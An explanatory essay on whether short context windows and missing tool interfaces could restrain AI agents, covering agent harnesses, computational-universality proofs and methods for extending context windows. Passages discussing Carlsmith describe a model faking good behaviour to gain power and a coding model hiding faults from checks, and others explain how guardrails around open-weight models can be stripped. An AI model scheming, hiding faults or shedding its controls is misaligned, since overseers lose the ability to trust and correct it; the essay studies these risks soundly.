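# Short context windows and missing tool interfaces as limits on AI agents, and what it costs to remove them

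## Context windows, tool calls and the idea of using their limits as a brake

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next in a passage. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and continuing towards a goal. Agents work best with a large context window, which is the most text a model can take into account at once. They also benefit from a tool interface, a fixed format through which the model can use ordinary software, for example to search the web or run a program.

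Some models are awkward to run as agents, especially on long tasks, because they have a short context window and no trained tool format. Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can try to add what it lacks. Whether these limits could serve as a safety measure depends on how much they hold an agent back and how hard they are to remove.

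### Tokens, attention and position

Before a model processes any text, software cuts it into tokens, units that are often a short word or part of one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives 32,000 to 128,000 tokens as the usual size of a model's vocabulary. Common words have their own token, and rarer words are split into several, so "cryptocurrency" might become "crypt", "ocur" and "rency". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers and produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

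The layers move information between tokens through attention. For each token, the model computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector for every token up to that point, and uses the resulting scores to set how much information to take from each. Doubling the number of tokens roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, which is one reason long inputs take so much computation.

Comparing queries with keys ignores word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would supply the same keys, so the model needs a separate signal for each token's position. LLaMA, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, provides this signal by rotating the query and key vectors. Its window is 2,048 tokens, and a longer input contains positions that were absent from training.

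Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, measured what happens then. Their yardstick was perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came *i*-th, the perplexity over *N* tokens is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

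A perplexity of 7 means a model is about as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones, so lower is better. On a collection of books, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had a perplexity of 7.20 with 2,048 tokens of context and more than 1,000 with 4,096. The window therefore depends more on the text lengths a model was trained on than on any fixed amount of storage, which is why it can be changed later.

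### The agent loop

On its own a language model only produces text. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a programming tutorial, shows with working code how that text turns into action. Most of the machinery sits in the harness, the ordinary software around the model. The tutorial builds a toy thermostat on Mistral Small, an open-weight model with roughly 20 billion parameters. One pass through the loop goes like this:

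1. The harness sends a prompt. It holds the user's request (check the living-room temperature and turn on the heat if it is under 40°C) and a description of each available tool, with its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.
2. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of text that names the tool `read_temperature` and gives "living room" as the location.
3. The harness recognises the text as a call, parses it, looks up the function of that name and runs it. The function returns 25.
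4. The harness appends the call and the result to the context and sends the whole record back to the model.

The model then writes a second call, to turn on the heat, and the harness repeats the loop. When the model replies in plain text without a call, the loop ends and the user sees the answer. The whole program is fewer than 350 lines long. The temperature function always returns 25 without reading a thermometer, and the model can't detect this because it receives only the text that the harness supplies.

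The fourth step is needed because the model keeps nothing between requests. In the same tutorial, a user tells a bare chatbot that his shirt is blue, then asks what colour it is, and the chatbot cannot answer. It succeeds once the programmer changes the code to resend the whole conversation with each request. *Position* (2025), a paper on how language model agents differ from traditional ones, calls this property statelessness: unlike a traditional agent, which carries a state forward, a language model has only what someone puts back into its context. An agent's memory of its task is therefore the record that the harness sends, which has to fit in the context window.

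The tutorial also shows how badly a simple agent can behave. Mistral Small sometimes guessed a room that nobody had named. When the heating tool returned an empty string, the model replied to the user that it had no access to external tools, although it had just used two. Returning "The heat is now on" instead fixed this. These are one programmer's anecdotes about one small model, but they show that an agent can perform poorly even when its loop runs.

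### Special tokens, templates and structured output

None of those four steps requires special components inside the model. The harness must be able to recognise a call, and three conventions make recognition more reliable.

Special tokens are reserved vocabulary entries that mark structure, such as the start of the user's message, the end of a reply or the beginning of a tool call. Each is a single unit, so a harness can detect it without mistaking ordinary prose for an instruction. Roitman advises developers to use a dedicated token for tool calls because it is more reliable than a phrase like "Now I will call a tool".

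A chat template arranges a conversation around these tokens before the model processes it. Every model family has its own, and Educated Guesswork printed the raw text to compare them. Mistral's template puts the tool descriptions between bracketed markers. The template for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI, rewrites the same descriptions as function signatures. For gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, the prompt ends with a marker that opens the model's turn, so the most likely continuation is a reply. The tutorial's harness didn't have to handle these differences because a free program called Ollama translated between each template and one common interface. However, a tool interface was missing from the version of Gemma on the author's machine, which did not make tool calls, and the tutorial points readers to a variant called FunctionGemma.

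A stray comma or a wrong argument name can make a tool call impossible to parse. Structured output keeps the text between the markers in a stated format, usually JSON, a standard notation for named values. One way to do this is constrained decoding, which blocks every next token that would break the format. In native tool calling, a model uses tools in the format and with the tokens it was trained on. A model released without native tool calling can still write text that looks like a call, but how often that text is correct has to be tested.

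### How the window fills

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, says that input and output both count against the context window and warns that an agent could exhaust it by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. *Context Windows*, a guide from the University of California, Santa Barbara for its users, says that the system prompt (the standing instructions), every earlier message, uploaded documents and search results also take up room.

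Suppose each tool call and its result take 2,000 tokens. This figure is illustrative, since a temperature reading needs far fewer and a long web page far more. At that rate, fifty calls produce a record of 100,000 tokens. In a 4,096-token window, two calls use 4,000 tokens and leave 96 for the instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and the answer, so in practice the window runs out of space during the second call.

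Current models have much larger context windows. UCSB lists the window sizes of three open-weight models, and Simon Willison, in *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, recorded in March 2026 that one-million-token windows were generally available for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The counts below exclude instructions and answers.

| Window (tokens) | Example | 2,000-token calls that fit |
|---|---|---|
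| 2,048 | LLaMA | 1 |
| 4,096 | the short window above | 2 |
| 128,000 | gpt-oss-120b | 64 |
| 256,000 | Gemma 4 26B, Qwen 3.8 27B | 128 |
| 1,000,000 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 |

Resending the record also costs money, because the model has to process it again before each new call. The model reads none of it before the first call, 2,000 tokens before the second, 4,000 before the third, and so on. Over fifty calls and a final answer, that adds up to 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens, though the record itself is only 100,000 tokens long. Serving software can store and reuse the computation for the repeated part, which cuts the bill but frees no space in the window.

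A harness that runs out of space can keep going by deleting old results or by replacing the older part of the record with a summary, which is known as compaction. It can also write notes to a file and fetch back only what the next step needs. Agents with large windows also have reason to keep notes, because a longer window still provides no storage between sessions, as the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out. All of these methods risk leaving out something the agent later needs.

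### Would anyone use these limits as a brake?

Some people want released models to remain tools that answer questions, because they worry about what capable agents might do with goals of their own. The usual ways of keeping a model in that role are external to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), for example, recommends human or institutional authorisation for consequential decisions, and permissions that let a system inspect records without changing them. Whoever runs the system has to enforce such rules. Once the weights are public, the person who downloads them runs the system, writes the harness and grants the permissions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that after release, a determined attacker can fine-tune the models to get past their safety training, and that OpenAI can neither add protections nor revoke access.

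A short window or a missing tool format looks attractive against that background, because it travels with the weights. Nobody has to enforce it.

Even so, no published proposal appears to rely on either limit as a brake. The closest is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose as an alternative to agents in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would estimate how probable an answer is and take no actions. It would also keep no memory between queries, so the same query would always produce the same result. But Bengio and colleagues explain that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into the next query would undo this. That is the agent loop described above, and an ordinary chatbot is stateless in much the same sense. Their proposal relies mainly on a training method meant to leave the system without goals. It doesn't require queries to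 be short, and a Scientist AI with an enormous context window would still satisfy the no-memory rule.

Bengio and colleagues mention short planning horizons as one way to make an agent less dangerous. A planning horizon differs from a context window, though, since a plan that covers a year can fit in 200 tokens.

Later versions of the proposal are even further from the idea of using these limits as a brake. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the organisation developing the system, emphasises training data that separates facts from people's claims and a training signal that does not depend on the effects of the system's outputs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) bases a formal safety argument on that property of the training signal. LawZero even accepts agency as legitimate if it sits in scaffolding code that people can audit.

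Other work mostly treats short windows as a side effect of cost. Chen and colleagues observe that training a model from scratch with a long window takes significant investment, and they treat LLaMA's limit as an obstacle to long conversations, document summaries and long-term planning. Developers have been working to remove such limits. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* puts the windows of early GPT models at about 4,000 tokens and those of current models at 200,000 or more. Developers have also been adding tool interfaces. OpenAI designed gpt-oss for agentic work from the start, with tool use and structured output included. A developer who withheld long windows and tool interfaces for safety would give up features that customers want, so it matters how much withholding them would improve safety.

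### How to grade a limit

Some limits can be removed by improving the harness, without changing the model. Others require changing the weights. The standard method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, usually on far less data than the original training used. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Where the model has a weight matrix *W*, LoRA uses *W* + *BA*, with *B* tall and narrow and *A* short and wide. For a square matrix 4,096 numbers on a side, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million values. At rank 16, where *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, LoRA adjusts 131,072, less than one per cent as many.

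With these means available to anyone who has the weights, a limit can affect an agent in three ways:

- **It prevents agency.** No harness and no affordable retraining gets the model to carry a task through repeated actions and observations.
- **It reduces quality.** The loop runs, but the agent loses track of its task, garbles its calls or fails more often than an otherwise equal model without the limit.
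- **It adds a cost.** Someone pays in computing, engineering time or slower operation, and the agent then works about as well as if the limit had never existed.

An added cost, unlike prevention, stops only the people who cannot or will not pay it, and how many people that is depends on the price.

The grade can vary with the task. The thermostat job takes two short calls and fits easily into 4,096 tokens, while the fifty-call job needs a longer window or a harness that discards most of the record. The grade can also change over time, since a window that ruins long tasks today becomes only an expense once someone finds a cheap way to extend it. An assessment of each limit should therefore cover separately whether anyone can lift it, how well the model works afterwards and what the change costs. A model's effective context, the length up to which it can use what is in its window, is often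 shorter than the stated figure, so an agent may still perform poorly after its window is extended.

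## The theoretical arguments: can a short memory or a missing interface keep a model from acting as an agent?

A limit can prevent agency only if it removes something every agent needs and a harness can't supply from outside the model. The theoretical arguments are mostly about what every agent needs.

### Three pillars of agency

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three pillars, each of which comes in degrees: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system, and a person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Intelligence covers knowledge, reasoning, learning and the efficient use of memory. Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so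 eliminating any one would mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk.

This is the best theoretical argument that a short context window or a missing tool interface can keep a model from acting as an agent. If one missing pillar is enough, a developer could make a model safe without changing its knowledge or reasoning. A missing tool interface affects affordances. A short window affects intelligence, because Bengio and colleagues count memory as part of it, and goal-directedness, because they hold that pursuing a goal requires a persistent state to keep track of it.

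Lacking a tool interface limits a model's ability to act but doesn't eliminate it. The model still produces text, which has effects when someone acts on it. Bengio and colleagues argue that even an AI confined to an isolated computer keeps some affordances, because it can influence its human operators. A user can copy a command out of a chat and run it, or a short script can do this automatically. With a script, what the model can do depends on which commands the script allows.

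A harness can supply a goal just as easily. Bengio and colleagues argue that a language model trained only to imitate text is not goal-directed, but that the right scaffolding (their word for a harness) can use it in a goal-directed way. The harness includes the goal in every prompt, and the model writes what a person with that goal would plausibly write. A 50-token goal takes up about 1.2 per cent of a 4,096-token window, so even a small window has room for it.

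Memory is harder to replace because, although a harness can store any amount of text on disk, the model can still process only one context window of it at a time.

Bengio and colleagues think removing one pillar of agency should be enough, but they would not rely on merely weakening one. Their own design eliminates goal-directedness and also restricts affordances, because agency is a matter of degree and safety measures need redundancy. They say some risk from agency remains even in narrow systems, whose intelligence covers only one domain.

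### What a short window can compute on its own

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a model with a bounded context window and no outside help, run without randomness, is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. That number can be very large. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 4,096-token window can hold about 10^18,453 different texts. We can infer little from this limit about practical tasks, because a laptop with no network connection is also a finite automaton.

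The same window looks much smaller when measured in bytes:

$$4{,}096 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 61{,}300 \text{ bits} \approx 7.7 \text{ kilobytes}$$

Whatever the model has to keep track of between one token and the next must fit in that space, together with its instructions.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, turned this observation into an exact result about transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They compared transformers with Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following fixed rules. If *n* is the length of the input and *s*(*n*) is at least *n*, then

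$$\text{WINDOW}[s(n)] = \text{SPACE}[s(n)]$$

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that a fixed-size transformer can solve with a window proportional to *s*(*n*) and no limit on the number of intermediate tokens. The right side is the set that a Turing machine can solve using that much tape.

The proof shows that a Turing machine can imitate the transformer by keeping the latest *s*(*n*) tokens on its tape and computing the next one. It also shows that the transformer can imitate a Turing machine by using its window as a queue. Each new token enters at one end as the oldest drops out at the other, so the model can preserve information by writing it out again before it disappears.

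Li and Wang's result partly supports the claim that a short context window keeps a model from acting as an agent. Without outside memory, a short window limits what a model can do, however long it reasons. But the window has to grow with the memory a task needs, not with the time it takes. Li and Wang give the example of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, which can take an enormous number of moves to solve but requires remembering relatively little at any moment. An agent's job can be similar. Fifty tool calls may leave a record of 100,000 tokens, but if a one-page list of what is done and what remains would be enough to continue, the job does not inherently need a 100,000-token window.

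Working in a small space takes extra time. In earlier constructions, the number of tokens a transformer had to write to imitate one step of a Turing machine grew at least in proportion to *s*, the amount of memory the machine uses. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, cut this to about *s* to the power *c*, where enough layers and attention heads can bring *c* as close to zero as desired. Ignoring constant factors, with *s* = 10,000 and *c* = ¼, the overhead falls from 10,000 tokens per step to 10.

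Both papers prove that suitable weights exist, but not that ordinary training would produce them, so the proofs give little evidence about what any particular released model can do.

### Adding a memory outside the model

Schuurmans's main result is a proof that Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, can run any algorithm when connected to an external memory, with no change to its weights. The memory is a simple table that pairs names with values.

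The proof has the model imitate a universal Turing machine, one that can run the program of any other Turing machine. The machine Schuurmans chose has only 15 internal states and two tape symbols, 0 and 1. The table stores the tape, the current position on it, and one prompt for each state. A cycle goes like this:

1. The harness fetches the prompt for the current state and inserts the symbol at the current position on the tape.
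2. The model reads the prompt, which says what to do for each symbol, and writes one line of text. In state A with a 0 on the tape, the line says to write 0, move one place right and go to state B.
3. A short program finds the assignments in that line by pattern matching and updates the table.
4. The harness fetches the next prompt, unless the line said to halt.

Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state ignores the symbol, which leaves 29 cases. Schuurmans ran the model on all 29 with randomness switched off, and it gave the correct line each time. No other prompt can arise during the simulation, so every longer computation is correct too.

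The tape can grow without limit while the prompts stay the same length, so a context window that fits one prompt is enough for a computation of any size, provided the harness stores the tape.

The construction also used a home-made tool interface that needed neither special tokens nor constrained decoding. The model wrote its updates as ordinary text, in a format shown by examples in the prompt, and a few lines of Python extracted them.

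### Why universality is a low bar

A sceptic could say that the table and the pattern matcher performed much of the computation. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, accept that the parsers weakened the earlier result and set out to do without them. Their loop shows Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro two symbols from a long string, appends the one or two symbols of its reply to the end of the string, and moves along by one symbol. The model correctly applied all 2,027 rules in its system prompt, which is enough to make this arrangement universal too. It still needs a small harness to store the string, which can become much longer than the context window.

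Schuurmans and colleagues also show that a 4-gram model, a table that predicts the next symbol from the previous three, can imitate any Turing machine under the same kind of loop. Universality therefore requires so little that a model can have it even when nobody would expect that model to debug a program or book a trip.

The imitation can also be slow. When the string has *n* symbols, moving the simulated machine one place to the right usually takes *n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n* passes through the loop. For a string of 100 symbols, that is 980,400 calls to the model for a single move.

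Reliability is another gap between the proof and a working agent. Schuurmans describes the 2023 model's behaviour as brittle. Some other models failed the test, and the prompts took effort to design. Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably follow an instruction of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else", so Schuurmans had to rewrite the rules without the "otherwise". A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right fails as a Turing machine almost immediately. It would also complete fifty independent steps without an error only about 60 per cent of the time, though a real agent can sometimes notice and repair a mistake.

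A bigger difference between the proof and practice is that the Turing machine's rules determine everything that goes into memory and when to read it back, so the model never has to judge what is worth keeping. An agent researching a purchase or fixing a program has to decide which details will matter twenty steps later. The proofs don't show how well a model can do that. Experiments with small context budgets, covered later, are better evidence.

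Still, the proofs show that a short window can't prevent agency in principle once a harness provides storage, because the model and harness together can carry out any procedure a computer can. The proofs don't show how well they would carry out useful ones.

### A short window does not mean short-term goals

A short window would not necessarily keep an agent from planning far ahead, which might otherwise be a reason to favor one. A long-term plan or goal can fit into a short window, and a model with a million-token window might aim at nothing beyond a good next reply.

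Training affects how far ahead a model's goals reach, but this depends only loosely on how long the training episodes are. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses these episodes, which are the stretches of activity over which training rewards a model. Developers often use short conversations to train a chatbot to be harmless, yet they want it to refuse to help build a bomb that would not go off for a decade. Short episodes can therefore be used to instil concern for distant outcomes. Carlsmith thinks that training for long-term results, whether in long or short episodes, makes a model more likely to end up with goals that extend beyond the episode. Such goals could motivate it to fake good behaviour in order to gain power.

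Conversely, a short-term system can serve a long-term goal. In Carlsmith's example, someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. An AI that aims only at immediate approval proposes the next steps and gets its reward as soon as the person approves them. If the person can recognise good steps but not invent them, the AI's best way to earn approval is to propose steps that actually lead to the billion dollars. Carlsmith considers this quite a bit safer than giving an AI the long-term goal directly, and thinks such systems could do much safety research, such as finding bugs or running short experiments.

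That is a serious argument for short-term systems, but the safety comes from what the training rewards and from a person's ability to check the steps. Cutting the context window from a million tokens to 4,096 doesn't provide either of these.

Carlsmith also lists reasons for pessimism. People may be unable to check the steps or control which goals training produces. Systems trained directly on long-term goals may be more competitive. Someone could also fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one.

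Developers could lengthen a model's horizon by accident. Suppose a company rewards a coding model for software that passes quick tests, discovers weeks later that the model hid faults in some of it, and trains the model on those cases. The model may learn to stop hiding faults, or to hide them for longer than the company keeps checking. In the second case, its horizon would grow without any change to its context window.

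### The pressure to turn tools into agents

In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that people will have strong reasons to remove limits that keep AI from acting as an agent. Without such reasons, even limits that are easy to remove could last. The essay considers keeping AI safe by confining it to tasks such as classification and prediction, with humans approving and carrying out every action. Branwen expects these "tool AIs" to be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for the results of its actions. Even a prediction problem involves decisions, such as what data to collect or what to compute next, and a system that can learn to make those decisions has an advantage.

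*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

*Tools want to become agents* gives another argument, which doesn't depend on the market. In its example, a user asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources the user has, such as money, energy and social power. The AI is itself one of those resources, and an unusually effective one, so the best plan may be to put it to work on the goal. A system that only gives advice could therefore advise its user to make it an agent.

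Veedrac's essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, which Carlsmith cites for the worry about converting short-term systems, illustrates a similar idea with a story about a text predictor that has no goals of its own and a context window too small to hold a long plan. When a user asks how to achieve something, it writes a program that calls the predictor repeatedly, and the user runs it. The resulting system has goals, makes plans and works around the limit of the small window.

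There is fair reason to doubt that an ordinary text predictor would build itself a memory unprompted. Almost nothing in its training text would encourage it to make plans across separate runs, and if it started repeating old text just to keep it in the context window, training would penalise it for predicting badly. However, a person who wants an agent can still write the loop on purpose, which is the more likely route for an open-weight model.

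Carlsmith's more careful qualification is that the wrong outer program can make many things dangerous, but a system does not have all the alignment problems of an agent with its own long-term goals just because someone could misuse it.

The economic argument is a stronger reason to expect people to build agents in general than to expect someone to upgrade a particular limited model. A user who wants an agent can often choose another model that already has a long window and a tool interface. Removing the limits is worthwhile mainly if the limited model is better in some other way, such as being more capable or cheaper to run. If it isn't, its limits will probably remain, but they won't keep anyone from getting an agent.

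Branwen's argument also gives some indirect support to the idea that these limits hold models back. If training on actions and their results makes a system more capable, a text predictor with a loop added afterwards should be less capable than a model trained as an agent from the start. If most of a model's ability comes from predicting ordinary text, the difference may be small. We can't tell from theory alone which is closer to the truth.

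### When a stranger writes the scaffold

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the 2026 paper on Scientist AI, makes the most detailed attempt to separate a model from its agency. It divides the system into a memoryless Predictor, which estimates probabilities, and a Scaffold, the auditable code around it. The Scaffold calls the Predictor, and possibly other tools, and decides what to release. Any agency the system needs belongs in the Scaffold, and every choice between outputs must follow explicit criteria.

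The Scaffold includes a Guardrail. Before it releases an answer, it asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm *H* is if the answer goes out, and how likely if the system withholds it. It then compares the two on a log-odds scale:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_{\text{release}}}{1-p_{\text{release}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{withhold}}}{1-p_{\text{withhold}}}$$

If Δ reaches a chosen threshold, the system withholds the answer. For example, if releasing an answer would raise the predicted chance of harm from 1 to 2 per cent, Δ is about 0.70, and a Guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer.

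In this design, statelessness is an extra protection against strategies that need memory across queries. The design relies mainly on the Predictor's training and on the Guardrail. Its formal safety result applies to a Predictor deployed behind the Guardrail. Anyone with the Predictor's weights could write a different Scaffold with no Guardrail, no audit and a file of past answers. The result would not cover that system, even if the Predictor were as honest as before.

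The paper's abstract states that the guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor as part of an agentic system. The paper treats deliberate misuse and the safety of agentic scaffolds built on the Predictor as out of scope, and leaves interactions between several Predictors to future work.

Bengio and colleagues had already warned that a user could accidentally or deliberately turn Scientist AI into an agent through the feedback loop described earlier. They also warned that someone might try to do this for military or economic reasons.

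A short context window or a missing tool format is a weaker barrier than the one in Scientist AI, which tries to train a system without goals. Training has usually made an ordinary open-weight chat model goal-directed already, so someone turning it into an agent has even less to add. They need to supply a memory, a way of running commands and a loop. The skill to use these is harder to add, and a model that is poor at choosing what to write down will make a poor agent with any harness.

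Bengio and colleagues propose guardrails, security around the system's use, and law to deal with people converting a model into an agent, and they stress that technical measures alone won't be enough. Of the three, only law still applies once a stranger is running the weights on a private computer.

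## Training experiments on longer windows: positional interpolation and YaRN

The proofs above add storage outside the model without changing its window. Anyone who has the weights can also try to lengthen the window. Two groups showed in 2023 that this takes a change to one formula and a short training run. Chen and colleagues applied positional interpolation to LLaMA, and *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) refined the method on LLaMA and its successor, Llama 2. Those models are now outdated, but most large models still use the formula that both groups changed, so the methods still apply.

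### How rotation marks a position

The formula is rotary position embedding, or RoPE. Attention runs in parallel units called heads, and in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA each head's query and key vectors have *d* = 128 numbers. RoPE groups these into 64 pairs and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat dial. For a token at position *m*, it turns the arrow of pair *j* by the angle *mθ*ⱼ, where

$$\theta_j = b^{-2j/d}, \qquad j = 0, 1, \ldots, \tfrac{d}{2}-1, \qquad b = 10{,}000$$

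Pair 0 turns by one radian, about 57 degrees, for each token and completes a circle in 6.3 tokens, while pair 63 takes about 54,400 tokens. The pairs work like the hands of a clock: the fast ones distinguish neighbouring tokens and the slow ones distant parts of a text.

RoPE turns queries and keys alike. When the model compares a query at position *m* with a key at position *n*, the rotation they share cancels, and only the distance *δ* = *m* − *n* affects the result. The attention score is

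$$a(\delta) = \sum_{j=0}^{d/2-1} \left[A_j \cos(\delta\theta_j) + B_j \sin(\delta\theta_j)\right]$$

where *A*ⱼ and *B*ⱼ depend on what the two tokens are. A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which gives weights that add up to 1.

### Why scores can explode at unseen distances

Chen and colleagues found that a model with a 2,048-token window fails on longer texts even when the relevant passage is close by. The model fails to answer a question at position 3,000 when the evidence is at position 2,900, even though the score depends only on the distance between them.

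Their explanation starts from the number of waves in the formula. With 64 cosines and 64 sines to combine, there are always coefficients that keep the total small at every distance up to 2,048 but let it become enormous just beyond. Chen and colleagues fitted such a sum to random points. The curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 inside the window and went past 8,000 outside it, and almost every random set of points gave a similar result. Because the weights add up to a fixed total, a single distant token with an enormous score can take nearly all the weight from the evidence 100 tokens away.

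This demonstration used invented coefficients, so it shows what the formula permits but doesn't measure scores inside LLaMA. When Chen and colleagues penalised large coefficients in the fit, the curve could stay about as small outside the window as inside it.

Later researchers put more emphasis on the slow pairs, and *MrRoPE* (Tian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats them as the main source of the failure. LLaMA's pairs 41 to 63 don't complete a full circle within 2,048 tokens, so a longer text turns them to angles that never came up in training. The two accounts are compatible because training keeps the scores reasonable only at the angles it covers.

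### Positional interpolation

If large distances cause the trouble, one remedy is to make sure the model never meets them. Let *L* be the original window and *L*′ the longer one. Positions from 0 to *L*′ have to fit between 0 and *L* with even spacing, so each position must shrink by the factor *L*/*L*′. Writing **f**(**x**, *m*) for the vector **x** after RoPE has rotated it for position *m*, the new rule is

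$$\mathbf{f}'(\mathbf{x}, m) = \mathbf{f}\!\left(\mathbf{x}, \frac{mL}{L'}\right)$$

To extend the window from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, positional interpolation divides each position by four, so position 8,000 becomes 2,000 and neighbouring tokens sit a quarter of a position apart. Rotation works just as well with fractional positions. This is equivalent to dividing every *θ*ⱼ by the scale factor *s* = *L*′/*L*, and it adds no weights to the model. A pseudonymous developer, kaiokendev, published the same idea at about the same time in work on the SuperHOT model.

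The model now has to handle fractional distances, which are also new to it. Chen and colleagues argue that these are much safer. Training has made the scores behave at whole-number distances, and between two neighbouring whole numbers a sum of smooth waves can't bend very far. If *H* is the largest contribution any single pair can make, the score differs from a straight line between its neighbours by at most

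$$\left|a(\delta) - a_{\text{linear}}(\delta)\right| \le \frac{dH}{32 \ln b} \approx \frac{dH}{294.7}$$

An earlier bound covers the score at any distance, including distances beyond the window. Evaluated numerically, it is at least 2*dH*, which is 2 × 294.7, or about 600, times the interpolation bound. Chen and colleagues also give the figure of 600.

The 600-fold figure compares two worst-case bounds, one on how far the score departs from a straight line and the other on the score itself. It is not an observed reduction in scores. Peng and colleagues also found that the bound poorly predicted how a real model would respond, because it doesn't account for what the model loses when positions are compressed.

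### What happened to LLaMA

Chen and colleagues applied the method to LLaMA models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. They trained each model for 1,000 steps, with 64 or 128 texts per step, to predict the next token in long texts, mostly from the Pile, a large public collection. They extended the two smaller models to as many as 32,768 tokens, 16 times the original window. For the larger models, they reported perplexities only up to 16,384 tokens (33 billion parameters) and 8,192 tokens (65 billion), the latter a fourfold extension.

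For comparison, they also gave some models longer texts with the positions unchanged, which is plain fine-tuning, and ran this for 10,000 steps. These are the perplexities of the 7-billion model on books:

| Version | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 | 8,192 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.20 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Plain fine-tuning to 8,192 | 7.21 | 7.34 | 7.69 | – |
| Interpolation to 8,192 | 7.13 | 6.96 | 6.95 | – |
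| Interpolation to 32,768 | 7.23 | 7.04 | 6.91 | 6.77 |

Plain fine-tuning stopped the breakdown, but the model predicted worse when it had more text, which suggests that it made little use of the extra text. Chen and colleagues tested this directly by hiding a five-digit number in filler text and measuring how far back the model could find it in at least a fifth of attempts. After more than 10,000 batches of plain fine-tuning, that distance had grown only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens, while the interpolated models reached their full target length within 200 steps.

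Most of the improvement came from the interpolation formula and the first 200 training steps. With interpolation but no training, perplexity was 16.1 at 8,192 tokens and 112 at 16,384. After 200 steps, both were close to 7, below the original model's perplexity at 2,048 tokens, and the remaining 800 steps lowered each by at most another 0.2. Chen and colleagues think the model is only adapting to the new position spacing in this phase, not learning new knowledge, which would also explain why the choice of training text made little difference.

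The longest extension worked less well than the table suggests. On mathematical papers, the 7-billion-parameter model with the 32,768-token window had a perplexity of 2.24 at 16,384 tokens and 2.48 at 32,768, so using the second half of the window made its predictions worse. Peng and colleagues concluded that, even with fine-tuning, a model's output begins to degrade when interpolation extends the window beyond roughly eight times its original length.

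### What interpolation blurs

Positional interpolation's weakness is that it slows all 64 pairs by the same factor. At *s* = 16, pair 0 turns 3.6 degrees per token instead of 57. The slow pairs can't compensate, since pair 63 turned less than a hundredth of a degree per token even before interpolation. Adjacent positions therefore become harder to tell apart as *s* grows.

Some heads rely on this distinction to attend to the token immediately before the current one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaRoPE* that compression makes these heads attend to tokens further back. At *s* = 16, a token 16 places back has the same rotation that the previous token had before compression.

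Whether that matters depends on the text. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) describes each pair as a lens with a field of view and a resolution. A pair with frequency *θ* can order distances without ambiguity up to π/*θ*, and the smallest distance it can resolve is also proportional to 1/*θ*. Dividing *θ* by *s* therefore makes the view *s* times wider and the resolution *s* times coarser. The wider view is worth the lost resolution if the relevant distances grow as texts get longer, but not if they stay fixed.

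In a small experiment, a two-layer network learned to answer a question from a sequence of eight pairs of items. The correct pair was always in the middle of the sequence and at a fixed distance from the question. When the sequence length was doubled, the network without interpolation still attended to the original distance, while interpolation at *s* = 2 made it attend to the new middle.

Ordinary prose seems to stretch in roughly this way, which would explain the good perplexities on books. A list of sums doesn't, because adding more sums leaves the digits within each one the same distance apart. When Wu and colleagues gave Llama 2 long lists of short arithmetic problems, interpolation let it get some answers right beyond 4,096 tokens, but accuracy fell at all lengths, even those it had handled well before. At 16,000 tokens its perplexity on the answers was about 16, worse than the 10 it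 would get by guessing digits at random.

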